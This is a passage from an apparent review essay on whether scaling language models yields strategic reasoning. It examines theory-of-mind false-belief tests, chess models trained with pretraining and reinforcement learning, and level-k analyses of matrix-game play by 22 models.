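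This may explain why Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of token count. If extra text helps large models but does little for small ones, its average effect in a mixed sample will be weak, and a regression that treats size and text separately can miss it. The result also suggests that reaching human accuracy by scaling may take more resources than the extrapolation implied. If text has to grow in proportion to parameters, a model ten times the size of OLMo 2 13B would need about 50 trillion tokens.

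OLMo's training data is both larger than Pythia's and different in content, so comparing the two families doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. The late rise within a single OLMo 2 training run is better evidence that quantity matters.

### Misled by "thinks"

A large difference between the two ways of ending the story is not visible in the total scores. Averaged over its pretraining checkpoints, OLMo 2 13B got 67.5% of the false-belief stories right when they ended with "thinks" and 29.5% when they ended with an action. In the true-belief stories, it did better with an action (78.1%) than with "thinks" (50.3%).

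A likely explanation is how people ordinarily use "knows" and "thinks". Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store will usually say that Alex knows he did, because saying that Alex thinks so suggests doubt. A model trained on a lot of such language can learn that what follows "thinks" is often untrue, and so name the place where the wine used to be. Trott and colleagues found the same tendency in people's answers, at about the middle of the range for the models.

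The word "thinks" can override the facts of the story in these models. Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence to ask about Marta, who moved the wine from the garage to the fridge herself and must know where it is. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. Its answers about Marta also shifted towards the garage when David had missed the move, although his ignorance has no bearing on what she knows. The model had learned parts of the situation without connecting them. It could report where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it, but it tended to name the wrong person when asked who had first put it away.

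The best tests of belief tracking are the stories in which David missed the move and the last sentence doesn't mention his thoughts. A model that only reports where the wine is will fail them, and it doesn't have the word "thinks" as a cue. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B was only slightly above chance on these stories. Post-training (fine-tuning on examples, then training on pairs of better and worse answers) improved its accuracy more here than in any other condition. An average over all 192 passages can easily hide such a gain, which may be why instruction tuning had no significant effect in Trott and colleagues' regression. The word "thinks" still had an effect after post-training.

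Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families on the same passages and looked at the two kinds of story separately. Larger models did better on the false-belief stories and worse on the true-belief ones. Young children, by contrast, find true beliefs easier. Adults find the true-belief passages slightly harder, but the difference is far smaller than in the models.

If greater size had improved only belief tracking, both scores should have risen. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models also learn a stereotype that the absent owner is always mistaken, and that this stereotype grows stronger with size. They found a direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to "think" and showed that shifting the state along it changed the answers. They conclude only that the stereotype can help or hinder the models' grasp of belief, not that the models have none. Higher accuracy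 on false-belief stories alone is therefore poor evidence that larger models understand beliefs better.

### Kosinski, Ullman and the altered stories

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski proposed that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in large language models. According to Hu and colleagues, he tested 11 models on false-belief stories, and GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children. He concluded that either the models had developed theory of mind as a by-product of learning language, or the classic tests do not measure it.

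Ullman (2023) replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* by changing details of Kosinski's stories. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she expected chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that alterations like this remove the false belief. They turn the story into something like Trott and colleagues' true-belief passages, where a model fails if it predicts that the character will be wrong.

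In later replies, some researchers reported that GPT-4 matched or beat adults on broader sets of tasks, while others found more alterations that made the models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* adds that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published test stories, so its high scores may partly come from memorization.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that reasoning models were consistently less affected than other models by changes in a story or its wording. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's types of alteration, because newer models could have trained on the originals, and tested several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4, and Claude with and without reasoning. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning models find the right answer more reliably but have not gained a new kind of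 theory of mind. This is plausible, though the models' answers alone can't settle it. Either way, the improvement came with reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of answering, so it is not evidence for scaling alone.

The results of Kouwenhoven and colleagues seem to contradict this, because post-training for reasoning made the effect of "thinks" stronger in their tests. But they measured the probability of the next word, so the models could not write out any reasoning before answering. Much of a reasoning model's resistance to altered stories may come from the text it writes first.

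### How a model looks up a belief

Studies of models' internal workings offer different evidence, because a model that relies only on a stereotype shouldn't need to record who saw what. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person could not have seen it filled.

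They found that the model tags each person, container and drink by its order of appearance. It stores the tags for Bob and the bottle together with the tag for the beer. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their tags to find the drink's tag, "first drink", which it uses to retrieve the word "beer". If the story says that Bob can see Carla, the model does a further lookup to include her actions in what Bob knows.

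One experiment shows a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters using the tags. Prakash and colleagues took a story whose answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and another whose answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They copied the model's internal state at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it from a late layer, the model answered "tea", so the state already contained the word. When they copied it from somewhat earlier layers, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. The copied state must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story.

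Prakash and colleagues chose models that could already do the task, and they also report how other models did. Their results for the Qwen 2.5 family show the effects of both size and instruction tuning.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Accuracy when neither character sees the other | Accuracy when the story states who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, base | 28.0% | 6.1% |
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 94.8% | 71.9% |
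| 14 billion, base | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| 14 billion, instruction-tuned | 96.2% | 91.2% |

Doubling the size of the base model helped a great deal, and tuning the smaller model helped even more. However, the prompt opened with six instructions, which a base model may fail to follow even if it can track the beliefs. Size was also a poor predictor of scores across model families. An instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 52.7% and 38.8%, well below the tuned Qwen with 7 billion.

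Steele and colleagues tried to separate a base model's ability from the effect of the prompt. On the painted-cup task that the 3-billion-parameter models had failed, four worked examples in the prompt raised a Qwen model of that size to 87%, whichever painter came first. Part of the apparent threshold between 3 and 7 billion parameters was therefore due to prompting. On a harder task, in which the story states both what Anna believes and what is actually true, the examples raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 95%, but the smaller model still failed and learned to rely on the order of the sentences.

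Nested beliefs produced a wider gap. Steele and colleagues asked models what Anna thinks Ben thinks, when Anna knows that Ben is wrong. Base models with up to 32 billion parameters failed when they only had to complete the sentence. Qwen with 7 billion parameters scored 9% as a base model and 94% after instruction tuning. When the prompt split the task into two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, the base model's accuracy rose to about 99%.

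This weakens the argument by Sclar and colleagues that models need a separate belief tracker, because the base model could evidently keep track of a nested belief. But the prompt had already broken the problem into steps, which is part of strategic reasoning. In a negotiation, a player has to realize for herself that she should consider what the other side thinks she believes. Steele and colleagues did not test whether a base model can take those steps without help.

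### From answering to acting

A model can answer a false-belief question correctly and still misunderstand what the characters believe. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but get wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice also expects to find the ball in the box.

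Bawatneh and colleagues asked models to list every relevant belief of every character in 895 stories. The best model scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong statements. When the researchers supplied the beliefs and asked only for labels, such as whether a belief was true and who shared it, the best accuracy was 86%. Models often had trouble working out what each character knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists used for scoring, after the researchers checked its work against human annotations of 21 other stories. Some of the shortfall on the listing task may therefore come from disagreement about which beliefs are worth listing.

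A player must also act on the beliefs she infers. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could follow what people in a social situation believed but had trouble working out how to act on that knowledge. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested models in a 150-round game in which the model plays an employee who can work or shirk, and a computer program plays an employer who can inspect or not. When the prompt asked for a prediction of the employer's choice before each move, GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points, about the human level. Without that request, GPT-4.1 had not fully used its ability to predict the employer's choices.

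But better prediction can't fully explain the gains. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 points to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would have been. Across people and models, the groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being less repetitive against an opponent that adapts.

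## Chess models trained from scratch, and chess training for general models

Tracking what another player believes is of little use to a model that can't then choose a good move, and chess tests that choice directly. A good move has to work even after the opponent's best reply, and chess engines can measure precisely how good each move is. Chess models can also be small, so researchers can train families of them from scratch and vary the number of parameters, the training text and the reinforcement learning separately. Doing the same with leading general-purpose models would be too expensive.

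### A player without search that learned from search

Traditional chess programs search through possible moves and replies, often examining millions of positions. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play without such a search. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network has 270 million parameters and a rating of 2299, and solves 95.4% of puzzles from the chess website Lichess.

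Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated R can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^((S − R)/400)) points per game against an opponent rated S, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91.

Ruoss and colleagues trained an ordinary network to play this well without search, but its training data came from search, so scale alone doesn't explain its strength. The data were 15 billion pairs of a position and a move, each with a chance of winning that the engine Stockfish had estimated by searching. The estimates also covered moves that nobody in the original games had played, and ordinary game records mostly lack this what-if information. This shows that a fairly small network can absorb the results of a great deal of search, which is different from learning strategy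 by predicting what people write or play.

### From human games to puzzles

Shen and colleagues started from human games instead. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and put a range of them through the three stages developers use to make a reasoning model.

The pretraining text was about 54 billion tokens of blitz and rapid games that people played on Lichess in 2022, with no ordinary language. Four tokens describe each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for events such as check or castling. The models learned only to predict the next token. Shen and colleagues balanced the sample across ratings from 800 to 3000, so it includes plenty of weak play. They also removed every game that reached a position in the puzzles they used later.

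Fine-tuning then taught the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing one. For each puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated eight first moves and, for each, roughly eight continuations about five moves long. Shen and colleagues merged the continuations that began the same way into a tree and listed its branches one after another. A verifier such as Stockfish picked the best continuation, and the models learned to write the list followed by that choice. This step therefore also used an engine, but only to select among lines from a model trained on human games.

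The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 62,000 puzzles. Each puzzle has one correct sequence of moves. The model plays one side, the program supplies the opponent's replies, and the model earns a reward of 1 if all its moves are correct and 0 if any is wrong. It attempts each puzzle eight times, and training compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

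If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58, and training makes the moves in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, they all score the same, so there is nothing to reinforce. The method therefore needs a model that is already fairly good at the puzzles. A model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time will produce at least one success in 83% of such groups, compared with only 8% for a model that solves it 1% of the time.

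### What prediction alone taught

Before any reinforcement learning, models of every size kept getting better at chess puzzles with more pretraining, over a thousandfold range of compute. For a given amount of compute, the model size that best predicted human games was also close to the best at puzzles.

Chess is a favourable case for scaling alone because nearly every token in this corpus is part of a player's choice of move, so better prediction is much more closely related to better play than it is in general text.

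Shen and colleagues also fitted the standard formula for pretraining loss to their models and found exponents of 0.40 for parameters and 0.68 for data. Doubling the parameters therefore removes about 24% of the loss due to limited size, close to the figure for language. Doubling the number of games removes about 38% of the loss due to limited data, compared with about 18% for language in Hoffmann and colleagues' original estimate.

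### A law that joins pretraining and reinforcement learning

To find out how pretraining affects what comes later, Shen and colleagues compared 36 training runs that combined different model sizes, amounts of pretraining and amounts of reinforcement learning. They summarized the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1, the share of puzzles the model solves in a single attempt. L is its pretraining loss on human games it has not seen, N is its number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference of 10^20 arithmetic operations. Pretraining loss determines the model's performance at C_ref, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation adds g.

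The fit for puzzles of intermediate difficulty is f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L), where L is the loss. A second fit, which matches the data less closely, describes the same models after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. Evaluating both fits at three round values of the loss gives a sense of the sizes involved.

| Pretraining loss | Puzzles solved before reinforcement learning | Puzzles solved at the reference amount |
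|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

Reinforcement learning more than doubles the score in every row, but it does not let weakly pretrained models catch up. Better pretraining roughly triples the score from the top row to the bottom. Shen and colleagues also found a strong rank correlation between pretraining loss and later performance, at −0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and −0.99 after a large amount. The correlation is negative because a lower loss goes with a higher score.

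They could estimate a ceiling for the 20-million-parameter models, which were small enough to train until their progress slowed. Across ten runs with different amounts of pretraining, the estimated score with unlimited reinforcement learning ranged from 12% to 47%. All ten models were the same size, so the difference came from how much human play they had learned to predict.

Models with more pretraining also gained more from additional reinforcement learning. When Shen and colleagues refitted the formula leaving out one model size at a time, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. This is probably because a better-pretrained model succeeds more often in its groups of eight attempts, so it has more to learn from.

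The refits also come close to the kind of forecast that would count in favour of scale. When Shen and colleagues fitted the second stage using only the models with up to 200 million parameters, the formula predicted the scores of those with 680 million to within about 5 percentage points. But they already had the larger models' results when they ran this test, and the scores they predicted came after reinforcement learning. The result supports pretraining as a foundation for strategic skill but doesn't show that pretraining is enough.

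The law can't reliably predict how much larger models will perform either. Under it, progress is linear in the logarithm of computation, which must stop being true at some point because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. In a smaller test with ordinary text and maths problems, a language model with 1 billion parameters followed the same pattern as its pretraining grew from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. This extends the law to language but not to strategy in general, because maths problems have no opponent.

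### Dividing a fixed budget

When computing power was limited, Shen and colleagues got the best pass@1 by using nearly all of it for pretraining. As computing power increased, further pretraining brought smaller gains and the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Across model sizes, the fitted law puts the best share at about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million.

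Most of the budget still went to pretraining in all these cases, which gives some support to the argument for scale. But the best mixture always included some reinforcement learning, and its share was growing at the largest budgets tested.

The results differ when a model gets several attempts at each puzzle. During reinforcement learning, pass@16, the share of puzzles solved in at least one of 16 attempts, rose for the smallest model. For the larger models, it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, while pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt, kept rising. Additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation.

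Pass@1 can rise while pass@16 falls. Suppose a model solves each of ten puzzles 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16 is about 81%. After training, it solves eight of the puzzles 60% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises to 48%, but its pass@16 falls to 80%. Training has made the model much more reliable but hasn't widened the range of puzzles it can solve.

### Does reinforcement learning create strategies?

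Results like these are central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that base models match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts, and concluded that the training mainly makes existing reasoning more likely. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Yiyou Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

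This dispute matters a lot for whether scaling alone can produce strategic reasoning. If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model already has the strategies, and reinforcement learning lets it succeed without a hundred attempts. Their opponents think a model can learn some strategies only by practicing with a reward.

Because a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, researchers can see how training changes the probability of each one. Shen and colleagues first tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the model's existing preferences. If so, each move's new probability would be proportional to its old probability raised to a power α greater than 1. The best single α for a 50-million-parameter model was about 1.35, but this explained only 17% of the change in its probabilities. Even a separate α for each position typically explained only about half.

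Sharpening also can't put an unlikely move ahead of a likelier one. If the right move has a probability of 2% and a wrong one 60%, the wrong move starts out 30 times as likely, and raising both probabilities to the power of 1.35 makes it about 99 times as likely. If a right move rises from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, something other than sharpening must have caused it.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often brought correct moves with a probability below 5% into the top three. In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. The right move was still unlikely after fine-tuning but became the model's first choice during reinforcement learning, although another wrong move kept a substantial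 probability. Reinforcement learning also reinforced wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly rose.

This evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The 5% threshold groups moves with a 4% probability together with moves that have a probability of one in a million. A move with a 4% probability will turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so promoting it looks like elicitation. Promoting a one-in-a-million move would be a much better example of something new. The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, which had already learned from answers that an engine selected. The experiment does rule out the simplest version of the elicitation view, in which reinforcement learning only exaggerates the preferences a model already has.

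The models improved least at long plans. During reinforcement learning, they considered more alternative moves but did not look further ahead. Shen and colleagues report that continuations of more than five moves remained difficult. Even earlier, few of the 50-million-parameter model's written analyses contained the first four steps of a solution. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible lines, and a reward given only when the whole sequence is right gives no credit for a partial solution.

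### General models that could not follow the board

Hwang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on models trained on a large amount of ordinary text but with no special chess training. They used two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The prompt gave the position and a list of legal moves, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The training set had about 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles.

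One version of the training rewarded only the correct move. It failed completely for the smaller Qwen model and for Llama, perhaps because nearly all their attempts were wrong and earned no reward. Another version used the network by Ruoss and colleagues to score every move by its chance of winning, so better moves earned more. This generally worked better, but all the models levelled off at solving 25–30% of the puzzles, while a chess model rated 1800 solves 66.5%.

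Training on better examples of reasoning did not help. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 explanations written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Both models wrote more thorough analyses, but Llama reached a lower level than before and the other model reached about the same level.

Hwang and colleagues blame gaps in what the models learned during pretraining. They gave the original models a position and one to five moves and asked for the resulting position, and every answer was wrong. The instruction-tuned versions picked the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, barely above chance. A model that can't work out where the pieces will be is unlikely to learn to plan from a score given at the end.

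The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The position test required answers in a compact chess notation and failed any answer with a wrong character, so a model could fail even if it tracked most of the pieces correctly. More importantly, Hwang and colleagues did not vary pretraining. Shen and colleagues did, and their finding that pretraining limits later progress is better evidence for the same idea.

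Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, added some of the missing knowledge before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on conversations about chess rules and tactics, and then on reasoning from actual games. After reinforcement learning in which Stockfish evaluated its moves, the model rose from near the bottom of their ranking to the top among models without built-in reasoning, as long as the prompt listed the legal moves. The added knowledge may not be the only reason it did better, because its base model and training data both differed from those of Hwang and colleagues.

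A more drastic remedy is to connect the language model to a chess program. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system in which a language model with 3 billion parameters reads the internal state of a strong chess network. After an initial round of training, QUEEN's first recommended move in tactical puzzles avoided a serious mistake 73.9% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a version that received the board as a written list of pieces. In seven further rounds, QUEEN analysed the positions after its candidate moves and learned from the combined analysis, which raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

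That is far above any general-purpose model in the same test. A small system can therefore beat much larger ones with the right additions, but most of QUEEN's chess ability came from the attached network, and Stockfish checked QUEEN's training examples. The language model played very badly without the network, so the result is evidence of what a specialist component can add.

### Time to think

General models have improved at chess since those experiments, partly because they can now reason at length before moving. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. On average, the 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games and the other 29 won 0.7%.

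Chess skill accounts for only part of that gap. The models had to use separate commands to request the board, request the legal moves and submit a move, and those without built-in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by getting this procedure wrong. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and legal moves in the prompt, so that the model only had to submit a move, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini at its low reasoning setting rose from 73.3% to 96.7%.

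Comparing one model at different thinking budgets avoids much of this problem. Going from the low to the medium setting cut o4-mini's blunder rate from 11.2% to 4.2%, where a blunder is a move that reduces the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The share of its moves that matched the engine's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. Across several models, more reasoning raised scores by up to 20 points. Combining suggestions from parallel copies of o4-mini brought little further benefit beyond three copies.

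Liu and colleagues found the reverse effect when they made 13 models name a move immediately, without reasoning first. Nearly all of them played poorly. A model has the same parameters with or without reasoning, so much of its chess strength depends on the computation it does while answering. Scaling alone could still make that computation more useful, but neither study tested this by comparing base models of different sizes.

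Language models played chess poorly in 2025. In games against a chess engine, o3 at its low setting earned a rating of 758. No model in ChessArena beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and has a rating of about 1600 on Lichess.

The strongest models of 2026 play above that level. In February, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led a public chess ranking after a large improvement over the previous Gemini generation. By October, Bhaskar and colleagues had measured Lichess-scale ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at a high reasoning setting. A player rated 2201 should score about 97% against Maia-1100.

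The same player would score only about 5% against the median grandmaster, whose Lichess rating is 2730. Each model's rating also rests on only 32 games, which leaves a margin of about 120 points either way, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be luck. In April, Doroshenko (2026) reported a different ranking in *AI Benchmark Digest*, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 1869. Ratings from different pools of opponents are not directly comparable, so the rise from 758 to 2201 is a less precise measure of progress than it appears. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, so the best general models may now play better than the ones they tested.

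Outsiders can't tell how much of this gain came from size, as with other gains by the leading models. But the ratings show that general-purpose models' weak chess in 2025 was not evidence of a permanent limit.

### Opponents who make mistakes

Chess puzzles don't test whether a player can adapt to a particular opponent, which is an important part of strategic reasoning. In an ordinary game, the best move may depend on the opponent, but the correct move in a puzzle does not, because the player can assume strong replies throughout.

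Suppose a losing player has two options. A solid defence gives her a 10% chance of a draw, worth 0.05 points on average. A trap wins if the opponent falls for it and loses otherwise. Against a beginner who falls for it 40% of the time, the trap is worth 0.40 points, so it is the better choice. Against a master who falls for it 2% of the time, it is worth 0.02, so the defence is better. A player who always makes the move an engine rates highest doesn't have to work out which kind of opponent she is facing.

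Shen and colleagues' models may have learned something about such differences, because they were pretrained on games between people of very different strength. Predicting those games well requires some knowledge of which mistakes people make. Maia, a chess program trained to predict the moves of players at a given level, shows that this can be learned. But the puzzle training did not reward using such knowledge, and the tests could not detect it.

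The models seem to have been weak at predicting the opponent's replies even in the puzzles. Fine-tuning with written analysis at first gave a lower pass@1 than fine-tuning on the answers alone. When Shen and colleagues then replaced the opponent's moves in the models' analysis with those from the solution, pass@1 improved. Reinforcement learning later improved the predicted replies, but improved the models' own candidate moves more.

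The small models are also trained only on chess. Their training data contains no prices, promises or threats, and they can't be tested on bargaining. Liu and colleagues report that their chess training also improved Qwen3-8B's performance on programming, maths and logic problems, so some of what a general model learns from chess may carry over to other kinds of reasoning. But those problems have no opponent, so the model may have become more careful at step-by-step work without getting better at predicting what another player will do.

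## Twenty-two models compared on simple matrix games

In a matrix game, one player picks a row and the other a column from a small table of payoffs, usually without knowing each other's choice. Unlike in a chess puzzle, the right choice can depend entirely on what the other player does, and there are few other ways to make a mistake. Models need no special training to play, so researchers can easily compare many general-purpose models.

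Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, used simple matrix games to examine whether scaling up is enough to produce strategic reasoning. They tested 22 models, from 1.5 billion to more than 400 billion parameters, and concluded that size alone does not determine how well a model reasons. This conclusion is plausible, but several of the scores behind it are misleading.

### Thirteen games, thirty answers each

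Nine of the 13 settings are versions of three games in which both players know all the payoffs. In the competitive game, the players' interests are mostly opposed. In the cooperation game, known as the stag hunt, players get the most by working together, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. The mixed-motive game is based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both are worse off if both defect. Each game has a basic version and two versions with altered payoffs.

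In the sequential game, one player moves before the other. In two Bayesian games, the players know only how likely each of two payoff tables is to apply. In the signalling game, one player sees the true table while the other sees a false one and knows that it is false.

Every model gave 30 independent answers in each game. Its instructions were to maximize its own payoff and to reply with only the number of a row or column, without any thinking. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 still reasoned at length before replying.

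### From thirty choices to one depth

Jia and colleagues summarized the 30 answers in two numbers. The first, τ (tau), is the average depth of reasoning, counted in the levels of level-k reasoning. Their theory treats each answer as coming from a player whose level is drawn at random from a Poisson distribution with mean τ. The other number, γ (gamma), measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. A level-k player expects the others to be a mixture of lower levels, works out the payoff U she expects from each option, and picks an option with a probability proportional to

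exp(γ × k × U)

A level-0 player has k = 0, so she picks at random. The basic cooperation game shows how the formula works. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| Play safe | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

A level-1 player thinks the other player chooses at random, so she expects 4 points from cooperating and 6 from playing safe. If γ is 0.5, the two options have weights of e² = 7.4 and e³ = 20.1, so she plays safe with probability 20.1/27.5, or 73%.

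If τ is 1, a level-2 player thinks the other is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. She expects even less cooperation and plays safe 94% of the time. When its predictions are averaged over all levels, the theory predicts safe play in about 70% of answers. To score a model, Jia and colleagues searched for the τ and γ that made its answers most likely.

By this measure, reasoning models did best. Counting ties, o3-mini had the highest τ in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models in the test, led in none. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters had the highest score, 3.895, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 1.368.

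### A Llama fifty times larger

The most direct test of size compares two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The larger one had a higher τ in five games and a lower one in eight. The values of γ change how this result should be interpreted. Taken alone, the τ values would be strong evidence against scale, since a fiftyfold increase in parameters seems to have made the model slightly worse.

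| Game | 8 billion: τ | 8 billion: γ | 405 billion: τ | 405 billion: γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic competitive | 1.298 | 0.000 | 0.988 | 1.461 |
| Basic cooperation | 1.066 | 1.009 | 0.379 | 0.000 |
| Basic prisoner's dilemma | 1.431 | 0.337 | 1.368 | 0.025 |
| Bayesian, equal chances | 0.340 | 0.000 | 1.658 | 0.000 |

When γ is 0, every option has the same weight at every level. The theory therefore predicts random choice whatever τ is, so the answers contain no information about depth, and the reported τ is the value at which the search happened to stop. γ is 0 for both models in the Bayesian game, so the larger model's higher τ (1.658 against 0.340) is not evidence that it reasons more deeply.

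The large Llama's lower "depth" in the basic competitive game is misleading too. Jia and colleagues also report how well the theory fits each model's answers. The theory gives a typical pair of choices a probability of 11% for the small Llama, exactly what random guessing would give, and 19% for the large one. Only the large model's choices responded to the payoffs in the way the theory predicts.

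In only two of the nine competitive, cooperation and mixed-motive games is γ above 0 for both Llamas, and in both cases the fits are barely better than chance. Comparing the two models therefore provides very little evidence about whether size helps or hurts. Even with clean scores, the test would have been limited, because both models are post-trained and the prompt did not let either write out its reasoning. Doing so might have helped the larger one more.

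### DeepSeek before and after reasoning training

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, so they don't differ in size or pretraining text. R1 had further reinforcement learning to make it a reasoning model. R1's τ was higher than V3's in 10 of the 13 games, and by a wide margin in all three cooperation games. In the basic cooperation game, for example, R1 scored 3.550 and V3 scored 0.183. In the basic competitive game, R1 scored no higher than V3 (0.075 against 0.142), and both fits were close to chance.

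R1's gains could come from its different post-training, from doing far more computation before answering, or both. It averaged about 1,800 tokens per answer in the basic cooperation game, while V3 had to reply at once. When Jia and colleagues asked V3 to explain its reasoning step by step, its τ in that game rose from 0.183 to 3.269, most of the way to R1's score. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, V3's τ rose from 1.399 to 2.815, slightly above R1's. But in the cooperation game with higher payoffs, it reached only 1.322, compared with R1's 4.226.

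So some of the gap seems to come from having room to reason, which V3 could use without R1's training. But V3 is itself post-trained, so this doesn't show what the shared base model could do.

Writing out the steps did not help every model. In the basic competitive game, it raised the τ of Claude 3 Opus from 1.131 to 4.264 but lowered that of GPT-4o from 1.543 to 0.511. Claude misread some cells of the table and then corrected the errors. GPT-4o's reasoning started from the mistaken assumption that its opponent only wanted to hurt it, and its later steps relied on that assumption.

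Longer reasoning did not reliably lead to better choices either. R1 wrote about 11,000 tokens per answer in the basic competitive game, six times as many as in the cooperation game, and got its lowest score there. Jia and colleagues describe repeated self-doubt in these long answers. But a hard problem can make a model both write more and do worse, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning lowered R1's score.

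### Does a higher τ mean deeper reasoning?

The jump from V3 to R1 in the basic cooperation game may not be a gain in strategic skill at all. By the formula, a player at any level above 0 prefers to play safe in that game. A model that cooperates 30 times out of 30, aiming for the outcome that is best for both players, contradicts the theory at every level, and the closest the theory can get is to call it random. V3's answers fit at chance, so V3 may have been guessing or it may have been cooperating steadily. (The supplementary tables seem to have the V3 and R1 rows exchanged. The row labelled V3 matches o3-mini's fits in the cooperation games, where it is R1 that shares o3-mini's τ.)

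R1's fitted values imply that it nearly always chose the safe option. Two players who both choose it get 5 points each, while two who cooperate get 8, so a higher τ can go with a lower payoff.

The basic prisoner's dilemma has the same problem, because under the theory, steady cooperation can only count as noise. Models may well cooperate for reasons unrelated to depth. In *GTBench*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4 kept silent, the cooperative choice, more often than a weaker model did. They suggest that training on human preferences may have made it more inclined to act morally or to maximize the joint reward.

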